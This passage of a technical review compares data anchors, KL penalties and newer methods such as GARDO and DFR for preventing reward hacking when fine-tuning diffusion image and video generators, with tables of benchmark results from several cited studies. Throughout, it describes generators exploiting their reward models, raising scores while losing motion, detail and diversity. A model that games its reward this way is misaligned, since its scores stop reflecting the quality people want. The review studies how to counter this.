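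Ye, Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of motion to the denoising loss, which gives the model no explicit incentive to preserve the amount of movement. Much of a clip is predictable from its first frame, so errors in movement may add little to the squared error. Their case for the anchor assumes that real clips have perfect motion, but this explanation weakens that case because a model trained on such clips won't necessarily learn their motion.

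SHIFT avoids the fault, but it stays close to the base model on every measure and misses SFT's gain in appearance. Flow-GRPO, which uses no real clips, gets nearly the same scores, so SHIFT's main advantage over it is shorter training time. It is unclear why SHIFT behaves so differently from SFT even though real clips have at least ten times the weight of any rollout. SHIFT may have trained for fewer updates, or the reward's gradient may have been more consistent from batch to batch than the anchor's.

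The loss of motion looks more harmful on some measures than on others. VisionReward, a vision-language model that answers 64 questions about a video, gave the SFT version of Wan2.2 the highest total, 3.752, against 3.571 for SHIFT and 3.566 for the base model. Only eight of the questions are about movement, while 36 are about appearance. On the movement questions, SFT lowered the share of favourable answers from 45.4% to 37.1%.

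A developer can look for such faults by first running SFT alone on the proposed anchor images. Anything that gets worse in that run may also get worse under a strong anchor.

### Sharing noise levels between the two losses

SHIFT can draw one noise level for both losses or a separate level for each. Ye, Yang and colleagues compared the two options and then added their other components. All the trained models in this table use the data anchor and the short-range motion reward, and the scores come from the seventh epoch:

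| Additions | Appearance | Motion | Motion score | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 83.68 | 85.89 | 4.39 | 395.9 |
| None | 81.62 | 91.01 | 4.29 | 502.6 |
| Shared noise levels | 82.53 | 87.18 | 3.75 | 472.2 |
| Shared levels, updated reward model | 83.06 | 87.28 | 3.75 | 451.2 |
| Shared levels, long-range reward | 82.48 | 89.31 | 4.14 | 460.0 |
| All three | 83.63 | 86.98 | 4.35 | 401.8 |

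The run with the anchor but no additions still showed reward hacking. Its VBench motion score rose by five points, while appearance fell by two and FVD rose by more than 100. The table has no run without the anchor, so it measures the effect of the additions but not of the anchor.

Ye, Yang and colleagues attribute the damage to a mismatch in noise levels. The motion reward acts mostly at high noise, where layout and movement take shape, while an anchor that draws its own random noise level often acts at a different one. They conclude that this leaves appearance unprotected. Using the same noise level for both raised appearance from 81.62 to 82.53 and lowered FVD from 502.6 to 472.2, but it also reduced VBench motion by almost four points and left the motion score well below the base model's.

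This explanation is incomplete, because sharing doesn't change the average loss. If $\tilde\ell(t)$ and $\ell(t)$ are the squared errors on the rollout and the real clip at noise level $t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,t'}\big[\tilde A\,\tilde\ell(t)+\ell(t')\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\tilde A\,\tilde\ell(t)+\ell(t)\big]$$

Over many updates, the anchor covers every noise level equally often under either scheme. Sharing the noise level only affects which gradients are combined in each update, but that can still matter because Adam and gradient clipping act on the combined gradient. SHIFT also shares the noise itself, so for rollouts with negative advantages, some of the randomness in the two gradients cancels.

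*Timestep Weighting* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the mismatch explanation. The study measured gradients at different noise levels while fine-tuning a generator of small CIFAR-10 images with rewards. In successful runs, gradients from different levels agreed only weakly, so an anchor update at one level may do little to reverse a reward update at another.

Sharing mattered less in the complete system. When Ye, Yang and colleagues removed it, the appearance score fell by only 0.18 and the VBench motion score rose by 0.32. Sharing adds no overhead, but the evidence for a large benefit comes from a single comparison.

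Updating the reward model appears to matter more. SHIFT keeps training its reward networks on new rollouts, so they can learn to detect new ways the generator exploits them. In the table, this raised the appearance score from 82.53 to 83.06 and lowered FVD by 21. The difference grew with longer training. With both motion rewards but no updates, the overall VBench score fell from 84.76 to 81.90 between epochs 7 and 9, while the reward kept rising. With updates, the VBench score stayed between 84.6 and 84.8. The anchor and shared noise levels were therefore not enough to prevent collapse under a fixed reward model.

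The updated reward networks compare rollouts with real clips, so they too use real data to restrain the generator. Ma, Li and colleagues found a similar benefit on FLUX when they added their discriminator to a reward-gradient run on HPS v3. The UniGen-Bench score rose from 58.50 to 60.88, and the HPS v3 score itself rose from 12.21 to 12.94. Part of this gain may come from the Gemini images used to train the discriminator.

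### Noise levels in the other methods

The full version of DDRL matches the noise levels of its two losses, but ImageReFL and ReFL do not. ImageReFL applies its anchor at the noise level where the partly noised photograph starts, while its reward gradient passes only through the last denoising step, where less noise remains. ReFL applies its anchor across the whole range of noise levels. If it draws those levels evenly, only about a quarter of the anchor's training covers the late steps that receive the reward gradient. The rest is still useful because the same weights perform every step.

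The best noise levels for the reward term depend on the reward. Ma, Shi and colleagues tested six rewards and found that those for recognisable cars generally worked best with more weight on high noise than a reward for edge patterns did. The useful range also moved towards middle and low noise during training. On three rewards, a schedule that followed this shift beat the best fixed setting they tested. They did not use a data anchor, but their results suggest that an anchor concentrated on high noise could fail to protect fine detail later in training.

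### Why the published weights cannot be compared

The four methods weight their two losses very differently. The fifth column divides the anchor's coefficient by the reward term's:

| Method | Reward term | Reward coefficient | Anchor coefficient | Ratio | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | Loss from ImageReward score | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.00001 |
| ImageReFL | Reward rescaled to 0–1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
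| DDRL, video | Normalised advantage × log-probability | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 (2B), 0.000003 (14B) |
| DDRL, images | Normalised advantage × log-probability | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| SHIFT | Advantage × squared error | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 0.00001 |

The ratios differ by a factor of up to a million, but ReFL's anchor is not a million times as strong as the one in DDRL's image experiment, because the weights multiply quantities on different scales.

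**Reward scale.** ReFL's rewards have a wider spread than ImageReFL's rescaled rewards, and DDRL normalises its rewards, which removes their original scale. SHIFT uses the raw outputs of its reward networks, so the scale can change whenever those networks are updated.

**Averaging.** A Stable Diffusion latent for a 512 × 512 image contains 16,384 numbers. Summing their squared errors gives a loss 16,384 times as large as averaging them. Published formulas often show the sum even when the code computes the average.

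**Prediction target.** In flow matching, as Ma, Shi and colleagues set out, the same network output can be scored by its error in the velocity, the noise or the clean image. With $t=1$ as pure noise, the squared errors are related by

$$\|\hat\epsilon-\epsilon\|^2=(1-t)^2\,\|v_\theta-v\|^2,\qquad \|\hat x_0-x_0\|^2=t^2\,\|v_\theta-v\|^2$$

At $t=0.9$, the error in the noise is 0.01 times the velocity error, and the error in the clean image is 0.81 times the velocity error. If a developer changes the target but keeps the weight, the anchor therefore becomes weaker or stronger at some noise levels.

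Adam rescales gradients, so multiplying both loss coefficients by the same factor changes little. ImageReFL's coefficients of 0.001 and 0.00001 would work almost the same as 1 and 0.01. ReFL alternates between updates on the two losses, so even the ratio of its coefficients matters only if both losses share Adam's running averages of the gradients.

The weight is easier to interpret within a single method. Ye, Yang and colleagues varied $\beta$, the anchor's weight relative to the reward term, in runs with shared noise levels and the short-range reward:

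| $\beta$ | Rise in reward after nine epochs | FVD after nine epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 570 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 493 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 414 |

At $\beta=1$, motion and appearance deteriorated after the fifth epoch. At $\beta=100$, the setting adopted in the paper, FVD was only 5% worse than the base model's, but the model learned much less from the reward. Comparing this model with an earlier $\beta=1$ checkpoint that reached the same reward would show whether the higher $\beta$ preserved quality or only slowed training.

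### Balancing the two gradients

Gradients give a more useful comparison than coefficients because they determine how each loss changes the network. Let $g_R$ be the gradient of the reward loss and $g_D$ the gradient of the denoising loss. A plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta(g_R+\lambda g_D)$, and to a first approximation it changes the denoising loss by

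$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}}\approx-\eta\,\big(g_D\cdot g_R+\lambda\,\|g_D\|^2\big)$$

Suppose that $g_R$ has length 5, $g_D$ has length 0.1, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.2. Their dot product is then −0.1, so following the reward alone makes the denoising loss worse. These invented figures give:

| $\lambda$ | Length of the anchor's gradient | Change in denoising loss | Fall in reward loss |
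|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $+0.10\eta$ | $25.0\eta$ |
| 1 | 0.1 | $+0.09\eta$ | $24.9\eta$ |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | $24.0\eta$ |
| 50 | 5 | $-0.40\eta$ | $20.0\eta$ |

A weight of $\lambda=1$ has little effect. At $\lambda=10$, the anchor's gradient is a fifth as long as the reward's. This is just enough to stop the denoising loss from rising, and the reward improves only 4% more slowly. At $\lambda=50$, the two gradients have equal length, the denoising loss falls, and the reward improves 20% more slowly.

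The lengths must be measured on gradients averaged over many batches. On one small batch, the denoising gradient might have length 1 instead of 0.1, because most of it reflects the random noise added to the images. Matching the lengths on that batch would give $\lambda=5$, and the denoising loss would still rise.

If the images resemble the pretraining data, the consistent part of the anchor's gradient is close to zero at the start, so measuring the gradient then is not very informative. Measuring it again after a short run with the reward alone would show how strongly the anchor pulls once the model has changed. With Adam, the calculation should use the rescaled updates instead of the raw gradients.

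### Changing the weight during training

*Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (2025) introduced ADRPO, which sets the penalty's weight for each sample instead of using a fixed one. The weight is $\beta_0-A$, where $A$ is the sample's advantage. With $\beta_0=1$, a sample with an advantage of 0.6 has a weight of 0.4, and one with an advantage of −0.6 has a weight of 1.6. This leaves the model freer to change where the reward is high. An advantage above $\beta_0$ would make the weight negative and encourage divergence. Whether this can happen depends on the range to which ADRPO clips advantages.

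According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this improves alignment while maintaining diversity. It also relaxes the penalty most on the samples that the reward model scores highest, including any whose high scores come from its errors. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) likewise sets its anchor's strength with a function instead of a single constant.

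ADRPO penalises distance from a reference model. Its rule does not carry over directly to a data anchor, because real images are not rollouts, but one could score the real images as well. SHIFT's algorithm already computes an advantage for each real clip, though its loss does not use it. Weighting each clip by $e^{r/\beta}$ would train the generator directly towards SHIFT's stated target, the real data reweighted by reward. With a small $\beta$, however, a few high-scoring clips would dominate the training.

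Zheng and colleagues found that moderately larger weights on their own regulariser generally improved clarity and agreement with the prompt, but very large weights could reduce the reward or weaken that agreement.

### Caption dropout and computing time

If fine-tuning always uses captions, the caption-free prediction needed for classifier-free guidance can drift, because the same weights produce the predictions with and without captions. Ye, Zheng and colleagues therefore drop the caption in 20% of DDRL's denoising-loss calculations. They use guidance to generate the test videos, though not during rollouts, so both predictions have to remain usable. They don't report a run without caption dropout.

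How much time the anchor adds to training depends partly on scheduling. DDRL sends finished rollouts to separate reward servers and computes the denoising loss while it waits for the scores, so some of the extra work adds no training time. SHIFT saves time by training on each stored set of rollouts ten times. Reducing this to five made little difference to quality but took longer, because the model had to generate new videos more often. SHIFT takes 2.46 times as long to train as SFT, but this includes updating the reward networks, so the anchor accounts for only part of that time.

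## How well KL penalties and newer alternatives hold quality

A developer with no suitable set of images can still use a KL penalty, which needs only a frozen copy of the base model. Several studies measure the penalty's effect without a data anchor, and some compare models at the same reward.

### Computing the penalty

Flow-GRPO computes the KL penalty at every step of its own rollouts, while methods that train on finished rollouts first add fresh noise to them. Either way, the current model and the reference model predict a velocity from the same noisy image, and the penalty is a weighted squared difference between the two predictions. With the amount of sampler noise that Liu and colleagues chose, the divergence at one step of Flow-GRPO simplifies to

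$$\mathrm{KL}_t=C\,\Delta t\;\frac{1-t}{t}\;\big\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\big\|^2$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the step length, and $C$ is a constant that depends on how much noise the sampler adds. The factor $(1-t)/t$ is 81 times as large at $t=0.1$, where the image is nearly clean, as at $t=0.9$, where it is mostly noise. The penalty therefore puts most weight on the stage where fine detail forms, whereas an unweighted flow-matching loss counts errors at both noise levels equally.

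### Early evidence from PRDP

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, build the KL penalty into the training target. For two images $a$ and $b$ generated from one prompt, the network learns to satisfy

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(b)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)}=\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

where the probabilities are those of whole denoising paths. A network that satisfies this for every pair is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective.

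To test the penalty, Deng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the names of 45 animals. The reward was an aesthetic score computed from the image alone, so a model could raise it without following the prompt. DDPO, a policy-gradient method without a KL penalty, raised the score this way and produced similar pictures for every animal. PRDP with $\beta=10$ also raised the score but still produced the right animals.

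DDPO and PRDP differ in more than the penalty, but PRDP with $\beta=0.1$ failed in the same way as DDPO, which suggests that the stronger penalty kept the $\beta=10$ model following its prompts. However, a strong penalty also slows training, and all the runs lasted 250 epochs, so the $\beta=10$ model may have followed its prompts only because it had changed less by then.

### Comparing models at the same reward

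Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, report that in their experience a KL penalty slows the rise in reward, but runs with and without it look similarly hacked once they reach comparable rewards. They give no measurements to support this. They switched off classifier-free guidance in all their experiments, so their KL reference was probably the unguided base model, which makes poor images.

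Liang and colleagues had more success with a second reward. Training on GenEval alone removed backgrounds, and adding HPS restored them. Long training still led to reward hacking, so they also recommend stopping early.

Liu and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping. Flow-GRPO reached 95% on GenEval with and without the penalty, although the run with the penalty took longer. The penalty prevented nearly all of the loss of image quality described earlier.

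He et al. make a similar comparison with DiffusionNFT. Without a penalty, GenEval accuracy reached 0.94 after 400 steps, while HPS v3, a reward not used in training, fell from the base model's 9.70 to 5.66. With a penalty, accuracy reached 0.90 after 1,200 steps and HPS v3 was 10.04. The difference in accuracy is too small to explain the difference in HPS v3. Between steps 400 and 1,200 of the penalised run, accuracy rose by 0.18 and HPS v3 fell by 1.47. At that rate, a further 0.04 of accuracy would lower HPS v3 by about 0.3. The penalty helped diversity much less, which was 21.8 for the base model, 11.8 without the penalty and 13.7 with it.

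The most careful evidence comes from Passaro and colleagues, who varied the weight of the KL penalty in RAM, a method that trains on finished rollouts. They ran three random seeds per setting and measured the first checkpoint that reached a given reward. For every prompt they generated 64 images and compared them with 64 from the base model:

| Reward reached | KL weight | FID from base model | Diversity |
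|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval 0.95 | 1 | 132.9 | 0.163 |
| | 2 | 117.0 | 0.170 |
| | 3 | 113.2 | 0.184 |
| Text rendering 0.96 | 2 | 219.1 | 0.128 |
| | 4 | 138.0 | 0.185 |
| | 5 | 136.8 | 0.192 |

At the same reward, a heavier KL penalty left the model closer to the base model and its outputs more varied, so the penalty did more than slow training. FID measured against the base model naturally favours a KL penalty, but the penalty does not directly optimise diversity across seeds.

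The improvement is limited, which may be why the images looked similar to Liang and colleagues. The base model's diversity is 0.302 on the GenEval prompts and 0.258 on the text-rendering prompts. Raising the KL weight from 1 to 3 recovered about 15% of the diversity lost on GenEval, and raising it from 2 to 5 recovered about half of the loss on text rendering. Even heavier penalties kept the model from reaching the reward.

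Two other papers suggest that a KL penalty helps modestly. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* added an adaptive KL penalty to DiffusionNFT and got fewer white backgrounds while the reward stayed high. *iADD* (2026) compared methods at a fixed reward and found that a KL penalty made training more resistant to reward hacking, but that its own method did better without one.

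### Does an anchor change the path or only the speed?

A simple calculation shows how a KL penalty could affect speed alone. Suppose that each small update raises the log-probability of every image in proportion to its advantage, while the penalty pulls it back towards the reference. Starting from the reference distribution $q$, the model then passes only through distributions of the form

$$p_i=\frac{q_i\,e^{s r_i}}{\zeta},\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}=1-\beta s$$

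where $t$ is now training time and $s$ measures how far the reward has reshaped the model. Without a penalty, $s$ grows steadily. With one, it grows more slowly and stops at $1/\beta$. Both runs pass through the same distributions in the same order, so at equal reward they would be identical. A KL penalty would then be no better than early stopping.

With forward KL, the push on an image's log-probability is instead $r_i+\beta q_i/p_i$, minus the average over all images. The added term grows as an image becomes rarer than it is in the data. It therefore supports images that the reward alone would make rare, and the model no longer follows the path above. But in the earlier three-way example, forward KL produced more defective images than reverse KL at the same mean reward.

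Real training departs from this ideal because the same weights produce every image and Adam rescales the gradients. Passaro and colleagues' results show that even a KL penalty changes the path under these conditions.

The closest evidence on the data anchor comes from DDRL's image experiment. At similar text-rendering accuracy, DDRL kept the base model's ImageReward score, while DanceGRPO, which had no penalty, lost much of it. This suggests that the anchor preserves more quality at a given level of reward, but the two methods also differed in other settings. SHIFT compared anchor weights after equal amounts of training, so its results can't distinguish this benefit from slower reward optimization.

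A direct test would run one algorithm with the denoising loss at several weights, including zero, and save checkpoints often. It would plot quality and diversity across seeds against reward instead of training time. If the curves coincide, the loss only slows training, and early stopping would have the same effect without any images. If they separate, the loss changes how much quality and diversity the model has at a given reward. A run without the loss at a lower learning rate would show whether slow training by itself improves the result. Adding KL runs at several weights to the same plot would show which penalty gives more quality at a given reward.

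### GARDO: penalising only suspect samples

A KL penalty on every rollout also limits useful changes. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw between one and nine objects. Accuracy was 0.77 without the penalty and 0.41 with a penalty weight of 0.04. On prompts for ten objects, which the base model almost never gets right, the scores were 0.28 without the penalty and 0.09 with it.

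The GARDO method applies the KL penalty only to images whose rewards look wrong, roughly the most suspect 10%. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share it beats on two other reward models, ImageReward and an aesthetic score. An image that beats 95% of the batch on text rendering but an average of only 25% on the other two gets a suspicion score of 0.70.

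GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model at least every 100 updates, and sooner if the divergence passes a threshold. It also multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with the feature network DINOv3, so good images that differ from the rest count for more. It leaves negative advantages unchanged, so being unusual doesn't help a bad image.

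After 2,000 steps on the GenEval reward, the results were:

| Method | GenEval | HPS v3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty on every rollout | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity factor | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the reward of the unpenalised run and recovered most of the drop in HPS v3. Its diversity score is less convincing, because He and colleagues measured diversity with DINOv3, which was also used in training. The version without the diversity factor avoids this problem and still kept more diversity than the unpenalised run.

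Replacing the reference removes the limit on total distance from the base model, because in the calculation above each replacement lets $s$ start growing again from zero relative to the new reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested such resets in language models. In theory, five rounds with a KL weight of 0.3 should end where one round with a weight of 0.06 does, because $5/0.3=1/0.06$. The training rewards were similar, but the run with resets scored significantly higher on the reward that stood in for true quality, so resets can improve the path training takes.

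GARDO uses no real images, but it needs extra reward models, and He and colleagues leave open whether this is practical for video. A denoising loss on real images could be added without changing the rest of the method. Those images would stay fixed when the reference model is updated, so the loss would restore some limit on total drift. The selective KL penalty would act directly on strange rollouts that no real image resembles. He and colleagues did not test this combination.

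### DFR: acting on the distribution of outputs

A KL penalty compares two networks' predictions one noisy image at a time. DFR, short for Distributional Functional Rewards, compares groups of finished images instead. Passaro and colleagues add a second score to each rollout's advantage, which in the simplest version is

$$r_{\text{MMD}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_\theta}\big[d(x,x')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[d(x,y)\big]$$

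Here $d$ is a power of the distance between two latents. The first average is over other rollouts for the same prompt, and the second is over eight images the base model generated for that prompt. The score is derived from maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of distance between distributions.

Suppose an image is a single number, $d$ is the absolute difference, and the base model produces −1 and 1 equally often. After fine-tuning, almost every rollout is 1. A rollout at 1 is at distance 0 from the others and on average 1 from the base model's images, so it scores $0-1=-1$. A rare rollout at −1 scores $2-1=+1$, and training makes it more likely. Moving beyond the base model's range doesn't raise the score further, since a rollout at 3 scores −1 and one at −3 scores +1.

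Another version of DFR uses the Fréchet distance from the base model, and a third rewards only differences between rollouts, measured with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of similarity. All three keep the ordinary KL penalty. At the highest reward levels, the results were:

| Reward reached | Method | FID from base model | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval 0.96 | KL penalty only | 119.9 | 0.174 |
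| | with MMD | 110.8 | 0.196 |
| | with Fréchet distance | 112.0 | 0.193 |
| | with DreamSim | 114.5 | 0.225 |
| Text rendering 0.96 | KL penalty only | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| | with MMD | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| | with Fréchet distance | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| | with DreamSim | 136.1 | 0.224 |

Passaro and colleagues report a 29% gain in diversity, from 0.174 to 0.225. They trained with one part of DreamSim and measured diversity with another, but the two parts are closely related. The MMD version uses no feature network, so its 13% gain is a safer estimate. Even with the DreamSim version, diversity stayed about a quarter below the base model's 0.302.

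ImageReward and PickScore results were about the same as with the KL penalty alone, so the evidence supports greater variety and closeness to the base model, not better detail. The extra score lengthens each training step by 3% to 9%.

DFR needs no real images, and it preserves the base model's biases along with its variety. It would be easy to combine with a denoising loss. DDRL also trains on advantages, so a developer could add the DFR score to those advantages and leave the loss on real images unchanged. Using real images in the DFR score would be harder, because the MMD version compares several images for each prompt and most captions come with only one real image. The Fréchet version pools its statistics over many prompts, so it could use real images more easily.

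### How the reference changes the objective

*When Anchors Shift the Target* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines two references used in many methods that train on finished rollouts: a slowly updated copy of the current model, used to keep negative advantages from destabilising training, and a frozen reference, used to limit drift.

For a rollout with noise added, let $u$ be the true velocity, $v$ the network's prediction and $v_a$ the moving copy's prediction. With advantage $a$, many of these methods have a loss of the form

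$$\frac{a}{2}\|v-u\|^2+\frac{\omega}{2}\|v-v_a\|^2,\qquad v^\star=\frac{a\,u+\omega\,v_a}{a+\omega}$$

where $v^\star$ is the best prediction when $a+\omega$ is positive. Take a good rollout with $u=1$, $v_a=0$ and $a=0.5$. With $\omega=1$, the network learns to predict 0.33 instead of 1. DiffusionNFT sets $\omega=\beta-a$, so the target is 0.5 for $\beta=1$ and 5 for $\beta=0.1$. The term added for stability thus changes what the network learns from good images.

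Cao and colleagues therefore set $\omega$ to zero for positive advantages and to $-a$ for negative ones. Good rollouts keep their true targets. For bad rollouts, the two squared terms partly cancel and leave a push of constant strength, whereas a plain negative squared error would push harder the further the network moved. On text rendering, this rule and the best DiffusionNFT-style rule both reached 0.94 accuracy, but ImageReward was 0.83 with this rule and 0.67 with the DiffusionNFT-style rule.

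The frozen reference can change the objective too. Let $\mu_g$ be the distribution of the base model's images with guidance and $\mu_1$ the distribution without it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\mu_g)=\mathbb{E}_p\Big[r+\tau\log\frac{\mu_g}{\mu_1}\Big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\mu_1)$$

with $\tau$ as the strength of the penalty. Choosing the guided model as the reference is the same as keeping the unguided one and adding a reward for images that guidance favours. The choice matters because Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has an ImageReward of 0.92 with guidance and −0.50 without it.

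After training on GenEval, the guided version of the method scored 0.97 on ImageReward and the unguided version scored 0.54. However, Cao and colleagues used guidance here only when evaluating the guided version. On text rendering, where they evaluated both with guidance, the guided version scored 0.79 and the unguided version 0.83. Some of the apparent benefit on GenEval may therefore come from guidance at generation time.

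The same algebra applies to the ideal form of DDRL. Replacing $\mu_g$ with the distribution of the anchor images gives a KL penalty against the base model plus a reward for images that are more common in the anchor set than in the base model's output. Anchoring on good photographs therefore also pushes the generator toward images like them, which a KL penalty against the base model alone does not do.

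Cao and colleagues use no real images, but their treatment of negative advantages could be combined with a denoising loss. It would suit SHIFT, which relies on clipping and a small weight to control its negative squared errors. Replacing Cao and colleagues' guided reference with photographs would be harder, because their penalty acts on the combined, guided prediction and lets the predictions with and without a caption change together, while a denoising loss trains each separately.

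### Comparing the three kinds of anchor

The table compares the KL penalty and the data anchor with DFR's penalty on the distribution of outputs:

| | KL penalty | Data anchor | Output-distribution penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Prompts only | Captioned images, real or generated | Prompts and base-model samples |
| Extra memory | A frozen reference model, or almost nothing with LoRA | No second generator | Stored samples or statistics, feature networks in two versions, and the reference for the KL penalty it keeps |
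| Where the signal applies | Noisy versions of the model's own images | Noisy versions of the anchor images | Groups of finished rollouts |
| Detail and realism | Much better than no penalty at similar reward on GenEval, but noise textures in DDRL's video tests | Lower FID in Lee and colleagues' ablation, and preferred to a KL penalty in DDRL's votes | Similar to a KL penalty on automatic scores |
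| Diversity across seeds | Recovers part of the loss at equal reward | No test that isolates the loss | 11% to 29% above a KL penalty at equal reward on GenEval |

The evidence on diversity is strongest for the output-distribution penalty. It is weakest for the data anchor, because DDRL's tests rated each image or video on its own and ImageReFL's gains in variety came mostly from switching models. Human voters directly compared realism only for the data anchor, and that comparison has the confounds already described.

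Of the three, only the data anchor can also train the model on images better than its own. The other two measure distance from the base model, so they tend to preserve its weaknesses as well as its strengths. They are a reasonable choice when the base model is already good, but a poor one when its unguided images are the reference.
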